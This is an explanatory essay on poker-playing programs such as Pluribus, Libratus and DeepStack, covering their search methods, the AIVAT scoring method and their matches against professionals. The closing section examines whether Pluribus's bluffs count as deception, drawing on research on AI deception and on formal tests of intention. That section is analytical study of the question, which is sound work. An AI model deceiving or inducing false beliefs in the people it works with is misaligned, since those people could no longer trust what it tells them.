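| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Even flawed search greatly improved Modicum's results against Baby Tartanian8, but Modicum needed several values per position to win. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8's strategy.

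Brown and colleagues argue that their method suits poker better than DeepStack's, which took over a million core hours to train. DeepStack's network also takes more than 2,000 numbers as input, while a network they tested in Modicum took only 34. But they compared the programs' computing requirements and their results against different opponents, and did not play the two against each other. They acknowledge that DeepStack's approach has advantages, including that it does not need a good blueprint to start with.

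### How Pluribus searched with six players

Pluribus used an extended version of Modicum's method. Where its search stops, each player still in the hand chooses one of four continuation strategies, or a mixture of them. One is the blueprint, and the other three multiply the blueprint's probability of folding, calling or raising, respectively, by five and then rescale the probabilities. A plan that bluffs too much or too little tends to do badly against at least one of these strategies, which pushes the search toward balanced play.

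Pluribus can choose among the four strategies too. In Modicum, only the opponent could choose, and Brown and Sandholm found that this made the program too defensive. When more than two players reach the second round, the search stops at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. From the third round on, it runs to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm estimate that depth-limited search probably reduced the computing power and memory Pluribus needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

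Despite Libratus's success with safe solving, Pluribus used a form of unsafe search. Brown and Sandholm chose this partly because safe methods tended to win less in matches between programs. Unsafe search was also about four times faster, because players in a six-player game fold most hands immediately, and Pluribus could ignore any hand its strategy would already have folded.

To reduce the danger, Pluribus always started its search at the beginning of the current betting round. This allowed for opponents who had deviated from its predictions earlier in that round, though not in previous rounds. The search held fixed only the actions that Pluribus had already taken with its actual hand.

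Brown and Sandholm justify this choice by noting that unsafe search usually produces strategies with low exploitability when it starts just after new public cards appear. Their 2017 tests support this in eight of nine cases. The exception is the large two-round game, where unsafe solving started right after the flop and raised exploitability to 397. Nobody could check whether Pluribus had a similar weakness, because its game is too large for an exact calculation.

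### Positions made of beliefs

The public cards, the betting and both players' ranges together form a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game, this state has a definite value on its own, as a chess position does. If two betting sequences lead to the same pot, public cards and ranges, the best way to continue is the same after both. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that public information is necessary and sufficient context for computing such values. A program therefore has to consider every private hand consistent with what both players can see.

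DeepStack's networks learned to estimate the values of public belief states from randomly generated examples. ReBeL, which Noam Brown and other researchers at Facebook published in 2020, learns from the public belief states it reaches when it plays against itself. It searches from each one and uses the results to train its network, which makes its later searches more accurate. In a game with no hidden information, the public belief state is just the position on the board, and the method becomes similar to the one AlphaZero used to learn chess and Go.

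Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, took this further by using one algorithm for chess, Go, heads-up hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly hidden fugitive. It gradually extends its search in the directions that look most promising, rather than searching to a fixed depth. It plays all four games well, though specialized programs are still stronger at chess and Go.

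Public belief states become impractical when players hide too much. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. There are about 1.4 × 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so no program can assign a separate probability to each arrangement. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts in 2022 without searching during play. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a superhuman Stratego program that learned by self-play, searched during play, and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

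## What did the matches of Libratus and Pluribus against professionals show?

Nobody can compute how exploitable a program for full no-limit hold'em is, so researchers tested their best programs mainly by playing them against professionals. By 2015, limit hold'em no longer needed such matches because Cepheus already played it almost perfectly, but people were still ahead in the no-limit game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that Cepheus's strategy took over 900 processor years to compute and 11 terabytes to store.

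### Claudico's defeat

From April 24 to May 8, 2015, heads-up specialists Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk each played 20,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino against Claudico, a program by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm. Ganzfried (2015) explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the organizers used duplicate scoring to reduce the effect of luck. Polk and Les played the same deals with the cards reversed, as did Kim and Li, so if one partner held a strong hand against Claudico, Claudico held that hand against the other.

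Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon's Poker-Playing AI Loses Tournament* (2015) reports that Li finished 529,033 chips ahead, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les finished 80,482 behind. Together the professionals won 732,713 chips, or about 91 mbb/game. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, note that professionals consider this margin huge, but after 80,000 hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the match a statistical tie.

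### Taking the luck out of the score

Burch and colleagues designed AIVAT to get clearer answers from fewer hands. It needs a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any situation. Each time chance affects the hand, AIVAT adds a correction:

adjusted result = base result + Σ (average estimate over all possible outcomes − estimate for the actual outcome)

The correction lowers the program's score after a good card and raises it after a bad one. AIVAT treats the program's random choices in the same way. Suppose a program tosses a coin to decide whether to bluff or check, and the value function gives +300 chips for bluffing and −100 for checking. The average is +100, so AIVAT subtracts 200 chips when the program bluffs and adds 200 when it checks.

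These corrections cancel out over many hands, even if the estimates are wrong. With estimates of 700 and 100, AIVAT would subtract 300 chips half the time and add 300 the other half. A poor value function therefore removes less luck, but it doesn't favour either side.

The base result also removes some luck. An opponent can't see the program's cards, so they would have played the same way against a different hand. AIVAT averages the result over every hand the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to bet as it did with each one. If the program had three nines when its opponent called, the score also counts the missed draws it would have bet the same way.

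AIVAT can only correct for choices whose probabilities are known. These include the deal and the program's decisions but not those of human players, so some luck remains. Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that it reduced the standard deviation by 68% over a million hands that a fairly simple program played against itself. The number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so this also means about a tenth as many hands.

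### DeepStack and its opponents

In an early test of the method, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online between November 7 and December 12, 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them, and Moravčík and colleagues accepted only self-described professionals. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the best three who finished won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

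DeepStack won 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands, or 486 after adjustment with AIVAT. The adjustment used DeepStack's value function to cut the standard deviation by 85%, which moved the result from over four standard errors above zero to over 20.

Only 11 of the 33 players completed their 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat these 11 by an average of 394 mbb/game. Its lead was statistically significant against all of them except the best player, who lost an estimated 70 mbb/game. The figures imply that the other 22 players lost about 740 mbb/game, almost as much as if they had folded every hand.

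Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in heads-up play, and that nobody had shown that it could beat earlier top programs. The size of its win supports the first objection, since a professional normally hopes to win only about 50 mbb/game. The match shows convincingly that DeepStack was better than these players, but not how it would have done against a heads-up specialist like Polk.

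### Libratus against four specialists

From January 11 to 30, 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists: Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The organizers guaranteed each player $20,000 from a $200,000 prize pool and divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer, who received only the guarantee. Players who were losing to Libratus could therefore still earn more by reducing their losses.

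Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. This is 147 mbb/game, nearly three times the win rate a professional aims for. Libratus also beat each of the four professionals. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which means a program with no real advantage would get a result this extreme about once in 5,000 matches.

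That calculation treats the hands as independent samples of the same contest, but the professionals adjusted their play during the match, and Libratus added new responses to its strategy overnight. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and offer the figure mainly as a guide to how much luck was involved. The p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game, so the true standard error would have to be almost twice as large for the result to lose significance at the usual 5% level.

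### Pluribus at a table of six

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats in 2019. In one, a single copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The professionals came from a pool of 13 that included all four of Libratus's opponents, and all 13 had won more than a million dollars at poker. The professionals shared $50,000 based on their results, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand.

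After adjustment with AIVAT, Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* quotes Brown as saying that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by about this much.

In the other format, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whoever did better. Together they lost an average of 32 mbb/game (standard error 15), with Elias losing 40 and Ferguson 25. The copies couldn't deliberately cooperate, since each followed the same fixed strategy and had no information about who the other players were.

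### How strong is the evidence for Pluribus?

Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. The p-value is the probability that a program that broke even on average would do at least this well by luck. It was 0.028 against five humans and 0.014 in the other format, both below the usual limit of 0.05. A two-tailed test also counts equally large losses, which roughly doubles these values. Moravčík and colleagues used this stricter standard for DeepStack, and the result against five humans narrowly misses significance under it. A standard 95% confidence interval for Pluribus's win rate in that format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game.

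A one-tailed test is reasonable here because Brown and Sandholm wanted to know whether Pluribus was profitable. The second experiment supports the first, and combining the two p-values by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent tests, gives about 0.0035. Pluribus therefore probably had a real advantage, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

The result against five humans also depends heavily on AIVAT, since Pluribus lost chips overall. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) lists the raw result and several adjusted ones in mbb/game.

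| Method | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | −70 | 88 |
| Older correction for the cards alone | −98 | 85 |
| Kim and Sandholm's correction for the cards alone | −22 | 75 |
| Full AIVAT | +48 | 25 |

The raw result differs from the adjusted one by only about 1.3 of its own standard errors, so the two are consistent. AIVAT made these 10,000 hands about as informative as 124,000 unadjusted ones. But the full correction requires the probability of each action Pluribus might have taken, and Brown and Sandholm did not release its strategy. Someone with only the published hands can correct for the cards but not for Pluribus's random choices, so they can't reproduce the figure of 48.

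AIVAT is unbiased only if the value function is fixed before anyone sees the results. To show how the method can go wrong, Kim and Sandholm broke this rule by fitting value functions to the Pluribus hands. One of these made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because every chip a player wins is lost by someone else. With others, they could make any chosen player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical confidence.

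They say they know of no earlier study that made this mistake and that the original Pluribus results were correct. Sandholm is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent check. An outside researcher could settle this with Pluribus's action probabilities and the value function that Brown and Sandholm used.

The evidence that Pluribus can beat the very best players is also weaker. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the strongest player in this form of poker, played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus after Brown and Sandholm had submitted their paper. Facebook AI (2019) reports that he lost 5 mbb/game, with a standard error of 10, so he may have been as good as Pluribus or slightly better. Adding his result reduces the humans' average loss in this format from 32 to 23 mbb/game.

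### What the professionals noticed

Les told the *Wall Street Journal* that playing Pluribus felt "very hopeless". Hernandez (2019) reports in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* that Les repeatedly fell for its bluffs, and describes one hand in which Loeliger did too.

Pluribus held A♣ 2♣ and raised to 250 chips before the flop, and two players called. The flop was K♣ J♠ 5♦. Pluribus had no pair but bet 800, the size of the pot, and only Loeliger called. The turn was the 3♥, so a four on the river would give Pluribus a straight. It bet the pot again, 2,400 chips, and Loeliger called. The river was the 8♠, and Pluribus bet its last 6,550 chips with only ace high. Loeliger folded K♦ 10♦, a pair of kings that would have won.

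Loeliger didn't necessarily play badly. He had to risk 6,550 chips to win 13,750, so calling would have been profitable only if Pluribus was bluffing more than about 32% of the time. Even if he had known exactly how often Pluribus bluffed, he could still have lost this pot. Whether Pluribus bluffed at the right rate depends on all the hands it would have bet in the same way, so one hand that a newspaper picked for its drama is little evidence either way.

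The professionals' other comments are mostly about this wider pattern. Ferguson told Facebook AI that Pluribus's hands were hard to work out, and that it was good at getting paid for its strong ones. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Elias says Pluribus's main strength was using mixed strategies. Humans try to do the same, he explains, but most cannot act randomly with consistency. Michael Gagliano noticed bet sizes that humans didn't use. He also told Hernandez that Pluribus never tired and just waited for its opponents to make mistakes.

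Pluribus learned without any records of human play, so its play offers an independent check on traditional poker advice. The results supported the usual advice against limping, which means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually gave it up, except from the small blind, where a player has already put in half the big blind. But contrary to traditional advice, it used donk betting far more often than professionals do, ending one betting round with a call and then opening the next with a bet.

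Pluribus won with a strategy that included many donk bets, but the matches did not measure what those bets earned, so its success doesn't prove the traditional advice against donk betting wrong. Some of its habits could also be mistakes, because its training method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with six players.

### Winning matches with an exploitable strategy

Win rates are a poor guide to exploitability in no-limit hold'em, as they are in limit. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a method called local best response (LBR). LBR has access to the opposing program's strategy but not its cards. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every hand the program could hold. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming nobody will bet again after the program responds.

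For a bet of *b* chips into a pot of P, with nothing to call, LBR calculates

value of betting = *q*P + (1 − *q*)[*w*(P + *b*) − (1 − *w*)*b*]

where *q* is the probability that the program folds and *w* is LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. If LBR bets 1,000 chips into a pot of 1,000, the program folds 40% of the time, and LBR wins 30% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × (600 − 700) = 340 chips.

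This is a crude way to play, because it ignores all later betting. But LBR follows the rules of poker, so its average winnings are a minimum for how much the program would lose to a worst-case opponent. The table gives LBR's results, in mbb/game, against four programs built for the annual computer poker competition.

| Program | LBR's winnings when it could only fold or call | LBR's highest winnings in any test |
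|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot, 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1, 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Each program could lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where every match between the top three had a margin of less than 24 mbb/game. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head, even though LBR won more from Slumbot.

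Most of the losses came from treating different hands as the same. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. LBR lost 536 mbb/game to this program when limited to those sizes, but won 2,403 mbb/game when it could use others.

LBR can also miss weaknesses. It lost heavily to the same program when using only the planned bet sizes, but a full calculation found that the program was exploitable for 90 mbb/game even with those sizes. LBR also lost to DeepStack, by more than 350 mbb/game according to Moravčík and colleagues. That result suggests that DeepStack avoided the gross errors of earlier programs, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's strategy was close to equilibrium.

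The exploitability of Libratus and Pluribus in the games they actually played remains unknown. Brown and Sandholm calculated Libratus's exploitability only in smaller versions of poker. LBR needs access to a program's strategy, and Brown and Sandholm withheld the code of both programs because people play poker for money. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/game, but that doesn't show Libratus is hard to exploit, since Lisý and Bowling expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable.

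### How long the professionals had to learn

Human opponents can search for weaknesses themselves, but this takes time. In their Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after gaining more experience against them. They suggest this may have happened because those programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

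Pluribus had no such guarantee either. Brown and Sandholm point out that its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals did not find a serious weakness. But 13 professionals shared the five human seats, so each played fewer than 4,000 hands on average. The four who faced Libratus played about 30,000 hands each, but Libratus was repairing its strategy at the same time.

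The matches are good evidence that Libratus and Pluribus could beat professionals who played them for a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about what a determined opponent with a copy of either program could do, because the professionals didn't have years to study the programs and couldn't run them on their own computers to test thousands of unusual bets.

### Dedicated poker programs in 2026

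Cepheus left almost no room for improvement in heads-up limit hold'em. Libratus and Pluribus are still standard reference points for no-limit hold'em. In their 2026 paper, Kim and Sandholm cite both as superhuman and test their new statistical method on the hands Pluribus played in 2019.

The best programs today are probably at least as strong as Libratus and Pluribus. Pluribus's blueprint took little computing power to produce, and the program ran on only two processors during play, so anyone able to rebuild it could now compute a more detailed one. But the strongest programs may not be public. Sandholm's company Strategic Machine holds an exclusive licence to technology from his Carnegie Mellon laboratory and, according to the university, applies it to poker as well as to business and medicine.

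Much of the recent published research has goals other than beating professionals, such as playing several games with one algorithm or winning more from weak opponents. ReBeL's results against the reinforcement learning programs of 2026 also show that a newer program is not necessarily stronger.

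## When does acting on private information become deception?

Linus Loeliger folded a winning pair of kings after Pluribus bet an ace-high hand as if it were strong. Whether Pluribus deceived him depends on what the bet did to his beliefs and on what deception requires. Kuhn's three-card game helps separate these questions, because anyone can calculate how each of Anna's moves should change Ben's beliefs.

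### Five acts in Kuhn poker

Anna can check a queen, bet a king, check a king or bet a jack. She can also say "I have a king" while holding a jack, although what she says has no effect on the game under Kuhn's rules.

Suppose she plays the solution in which α is 1/6, so she bets half the time with a king, a sixth of the time with a jack and never with a queen. Before she acts, Ben thinks she is equally likely to have either of the two cards he can't see. The table shows the probability he should assign to her actual card after each move, if he knows how she plays.

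| Anna's move | If Ben has the jack | If Ben has the queen | If Ben has the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a queen | 67% | – | 55% |
| Bets a king | 100% | 75% | – |
| Checks a king | 33% | 38% | – |
| Bets a jack | – | 25% | 100% |

Anna uses private information in all four moves, because a different card would have changed how likely she was to make each one. In most cases she also withholds some of it, since more than one card fits what she did. The exceptions are her bets when Ben has the jack or the king, because he can then work out exactly which card she holds.

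Checking a king makes Ben more likely to form a false belief about her card, whichever card he has. Betting a jack does so only if he has the queen. If he has the king, he can infer from her bet that she has the jack, because she never bets a queen.

The effect of a move also depends on what Anna would have done with a different card. If α is 0, she checks every card, so a check leaves Ben's estimate at 50%, and checking a king hides her card without suggesting a different one. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, a paper on planning routes that disguise their destination, calls hiding key information "denial" and presenting misleading information "deception". By these definitions, Anna's check with a king is denial when α is 0 and deception when α is 1/6.

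Only Anna's spoken claim asserts something false, but it need not affect Ben's beliefs. If she would say the same thing with any card, he learns nothing from it. He can also ignore her words and play his equilibrium strategy, which protects him as well as it would if she had said nothing.

### An intention to cause a false belief

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon surveys how philosophers have defined both terms. By the traditional definition, people lie when they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. Making a statement requires signs with agreed meanings, such as words, semaphore or a nod. Wearing a police uniform without being a police officer may therefore deceive others, but it is not lying.

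A poker bet isn't a statement either, because the rules give it no meaning beyond the chips wagered. So only Anna's spoken claim can be a lie, and it is one if she intends Ben to believe it, even if he doesn't.

Deceiving someone traditionally means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. By this definition, a person can deceive without saying anything, but a failed attempt is not deception. A person can also deceive by telling the truth. For example, Anna might have a king and say so, hoping that Ben will think she is lying and call. If he does think she is lying, she has deceived him.

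Now suppose that Pluribus sits in Anna's seat and bets a jack, and Ben folds a queen. The share of bluffs that makes a call worthwhile under the calling formula is always less than half, so if Ben is playing sensibly, he folds to a last bet only if he thinks the other player probably has the better hand. Loeliger's fold likewise made sense only if he gave Pluribus at least a 68% chance of being ahead. If thinking something probable is enough for believing it, Ben and Loeliger both falsely believed that Pluribus had the better hand.

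Earlier in a hand, however, a bluff can win the pot because the other player is uncertain, without making them believe anything false. In Ferguson and Ferguson's model with three rounds of betting, Ben often folds to a first bet to avoid the later ones, even though he thinks, correctly, that Anna is probably weak.

Intention is harder to establish, even for people. Suppose Anna has memorized Kuhn's solution, and whenever she has a jack, she rolls a die and bets only if it shows a six. She may not be thinking about Ben's beliefs at all, but the solution includes those bets because of how Ben would respond without them. It isn't clear whether following the solution means that she intends him to believe something false. The same doubt applies to Pluribus.

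### Definitions without intention

Mahon reports that Chisholm and Feehan define deception more broadly, to include preventing another person from acquiring a true belief. By that definition, all poker players would deceive each other just by keeping their cards face down. Mahon notes the objection that preventing a true belief only keeps someone in the dark, which is different from deceiving them.

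Chisholm and Feehan also allow deception to be unintentional. On that view, Pluribus deceives Ben whenever its bet gives him a false belief. But Anna also deceives him if she misreads her jack as a king and bets it in good faith.

*Formalizing Deception*, a post on an online forum, proposes a definition based only on effects. Evidence is deceptive if an all-knowing observer who wants someone to make a good decision would prefer that person to decide without it. A bet with a jack meets this definition when Ben has the queen and folds. If he had learned nothing from the bet, he would have thought a jack as likely as a king, called, and won. The bet is deceptive under this definition whether the bettor planned a bluff or misread the card.

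A commenter on the post argues that "deceptive" can describe either information that leads someone to believe something false or an action taken in order to present such information. Pluribus's jack bet is often deceptive in the first sense. It is harder to say whether the program's reasons for betting also make it deceptive in the second.

### Park and colleagues on Pluribus

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. This definition requires more than a false belief, but it does not require an AI system to have literal beliefs or goals. They argue that what matters for managing risk is whether the system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

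"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" gives Pluribus as an example of deception. In one hand it describes, Pluribus did not have the best cards but made a large bet that would normally indicate strength, and the other players folded. According to the survey, bluffing also helped Pluribus become the first AI to play heads-up no-limit hold'em at a superhuman level.

That milestone belongs to Libratus. Pluribus's achievement was in the six-player game, and Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* distinguished the two correctly. Park and colleagues repeated the mistake in the version of their paper that *Patterns* published in 2024. The mistake doesn't affect their argument about bluffing, since both programs bluffed.

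When Pluribus bets with a jack, it pursues an outcome other than the truth, because it plays for chips. Every other poker bet also meets this condition, so whether this one is deception depends on whether it belongs to a systematic pattern of inducing false beliefs. In the published version of their paper, Park and colleagues acknowledge that "systematic" is subjective and say they use the definition more as a guide than as a consistent standard.

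Pluribus played a fixed strategy, so it would bluff at the same rate whenever the same situation came up, although one hand from a video cannot establish that pattern. Its bluffs are systematic in the sense that every time it bet with a jack against Ben's queen, it would push a well-informed Ben toward the wrong belief about its card.

But the result looks different if the pattern includes all of Pluribus's bets. Suppose Pluribus plays the solution in the table and Ben has a queen. When it bets, he concludes that it has a 75% chance of holding a king, and it does hold one 75% of the time. Averaged over its bets and checks, the probability he gives to its actual card rises from 50% to about 56%. The strategy as a whole therefore leaves him slightly better informed, although this calculation assumes that he already knows the strategy.

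Park and colleagues' definition does not specify which pattern to count. Their comparison with humans helps if Anna, a human player, bets a jack because she wants Ben to think she has a king. If he believes it, she meets even the traditional definition of deception. The comparison is less helpful if Anna rolls a die and follows a memorized solution, which is closer to how Pluribus plays.

### Reading belief and intention from choices

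A more formal approach defines belief and intention by how an agent's choices would change in different circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition of this kind that Francis Rhys Ward developed with three other researchers.

By this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if it would not mind changing its strategy once that outcome was certain to happen anyway. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if:

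1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game resembling a bluff. A defender, who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for choosing the action that suits its strength, which for a weak defender is retreating.

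In equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender earns 2 points this way, whereas retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with 1. If the attacker was certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and earn 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The attacker acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, so it has a false belief by this definition, and the defender has deceived it.

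Pluribus's jack bet partly fits the same pattern. When Ben folds a queen, he acts as though he had seen that Pluribus held a king, and he would have called if he had seen the jack. By this definition, he falsely believes that Pluribus has a king, and Pluribus does not share that belief.

But the definition can attribute beliefs to Ben that don't match his own estimate. In equilibrium, he calls with a third of his queens and folds the rest, although he thinks a king is 75% likely every time. By the definition, he believes Pluribus has a king when he randomly folds and a jack when he randomly calls.

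The definition also requires Pluribus to intend Ben's decision, but not his false belief. A program whose only goal was to make Ben fold could therefore meet the definition.

### Does a bluffer intend the fold?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a more exact test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If the other action would be just as good only when several outcomes were guaranteed together, the agent intends all the outcomes needed to make it so, and no others.

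In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. Destroying the car is only a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

In poker, the test gives different answers for different opponents. Suppose Ben folds every queen to a bet. If Anna bets a jack, she wins one chip when he has the queen and loses two when he has the king, for an average loss of half a chip. If she checks, she always loses one. If Ben would also give up his queens when she checked, checking would break even on average and she would have no reason to bet. Her reason for betting is therefore to make him fold.

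If Ben plays the equilibrium strategy instead, Anna loses an average of one chip with the jack whether she bets or checks, so checking is already as good as betting, even without any guarantee. Taken literally, the test then implies that Anna intends nothing in particular by betting, not even Ben's fold.

This is true of hands that a player sometimes bets and sometimes checks in equilibrium, but not of all bluffs. In von Neumann's model, Anna earns strictly more by betting her worst hands than by checking them, so the test again implies that she intends Ben to fold.

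The test gives a different answer if it compares whole strategies. Suppose Anna still bets half her kings, as she does when α is 1/6, but stops betting jacks. Once Ben noticed, he would fold every queen to a bet, and her average loss would grow from 1/18 to 1/12 of a chip per hand. If he were certain to keep calling her kings at the old rate, she could stop bluffing without losing any more. She therefore bluffs to get those calls. When Ben calls a king with his queen, he acts as though he had seen a jack. On this reading, Anna's strategy deceives Ben about her kings, even though each king bet, taken alone, makes him more confident of her real card.

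### Turning the card face up

The best argument that bluffing is deception starts from the fact that a bluff on the last bet of a hand gains chips only when the opponent misjudges it and folds a better hand. If Ben could see Anna's jack, he would never fold a queen to it, so she would stop betting it.

Pluribus's training supports this argument. The program learned to bluff because players with better hands folded to its bluffs often enough in simulated play. The folds are therefore not accidental, even though nobody told the program to cause them.

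However, the visible-card test shows only that a bluff depends on hidden information, as other actions do too. If Ben could see Anna's king, he would never call her bet, and she would win 1 chip instead of an average of 7/6. A bidder in a sealed auction might also bid differently if rivals could see the bid, but sealing it does not deceive anyone.

A change in behaviour can also have an irrelevant cause. Ward and colleagues describe a case in which the language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, their test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because it stopped once the user already knew how.

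To show intention, the test has to make the false belief certain and determine whether Anna would still need to bluff. Seeing that she stops bluffing when the false belief is impossible isn't enough. Suppose that Ben will think Anna has a king whatever she does, and that he folds to any bet if he thinks so. Even with this false belief guaranteed, she still has to bet her jack, because if she checks, he will check his queen and win the showdown.

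But suppose he also had to choose between paying a chip and folding even if she checked. He would then fold without her having to bet. Her reason to bet disappears only when both the false belief and the choice are guaranteed, so by Ward and colleagues' rule for actions with several reasons, she intends the two together. Her bluff works partly through his false belief, whereas the destruction of Alice's car contributed nothing to Bob's plan.

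This is a better argument for deception than the visible-card test alone, but it applies only when bluffing is better than checking. It also describes an agent that would notice the change and adapt, which Pluribus could not do during a match. If a hidden camera showed its cards to everyone else at the table, Pluribus would keep bluffing unless someone changed its search to treat the cards as visible or retrained it under those rules.

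Ward and colleagues apply their test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained on levels with the coin in varying places, changed its route.

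By the same standard, Pluribus's fixed strategy would show no intention to make opponents fold, because Pluribus would play the same way even if they were certain to fold anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the CoinRun program could see the coin, while Pluribus could not observe what its opponents were certain to do. It still suggests that any intention belongs to the training and search that produce the strategy, not to the finished strategy alone.

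### Playing for chips

The best argument against calling Pluribus's bluffs deception is that Pluribus does not aim to create false beliefs. CFR counts only chips won and lost, so an opponent's mistaken belief earns no reward in itself. Pluribus also does not choose a bluff to misrepresent one particular hand, since it plans simultaneously for every hand it could hold.

In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown said of Pluribus, "It's focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable." The reporter, not Brown, adds that Pluribus sees bluffing as a strategy for making opponents fold rather than as a lie. Brown also said that the program "knows" opponents would fold if it bet only good hands, which credits it with some understanding of how they think. Even if a bluff isn't a lie, it can deceive, because deceiving doesn't require a statement.

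A player whose goal is to win chips can still intend to create false beliefs as a means of winning them. A swindler wants money, but still intends to mislead his victims to get it. Ward and colleagues make a similar point about a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. The robot also intends to get the beans, because it needs them to make the coffee.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes model-free deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, from model-based deception, in which the agent targets another's reasoning. Pluribus learned its blueprint strategy by trial and error, but during play its search starts from the probabilities that an outside observer would give to its possible hands. It therefore represents what others could infer about its hand, though it has no separate goal of misleading them.

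Whether this amounts to an intention depends partly on which theory of mind one accepts. In an appendix, Park and colleagues discuss theories in which having a goal means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. Pluribus easily meets this standard for the goal of winning chips, and perhaps for the goal of making opponents with better hands fold. Other theories require mental representations that can be true or false and that influence behaviour. Pluribus's probabilities might meet some of those conditions, but whether they are enough is controversial.

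Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, rejects such attributions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), he says that AI systems optimize their behaviour using every available option but have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive. This is a reasonable description of how Pluribus learned, but it assumes that a system needs a concept of deception to intend to deceive, which Ward and colleagues' definition does not require.

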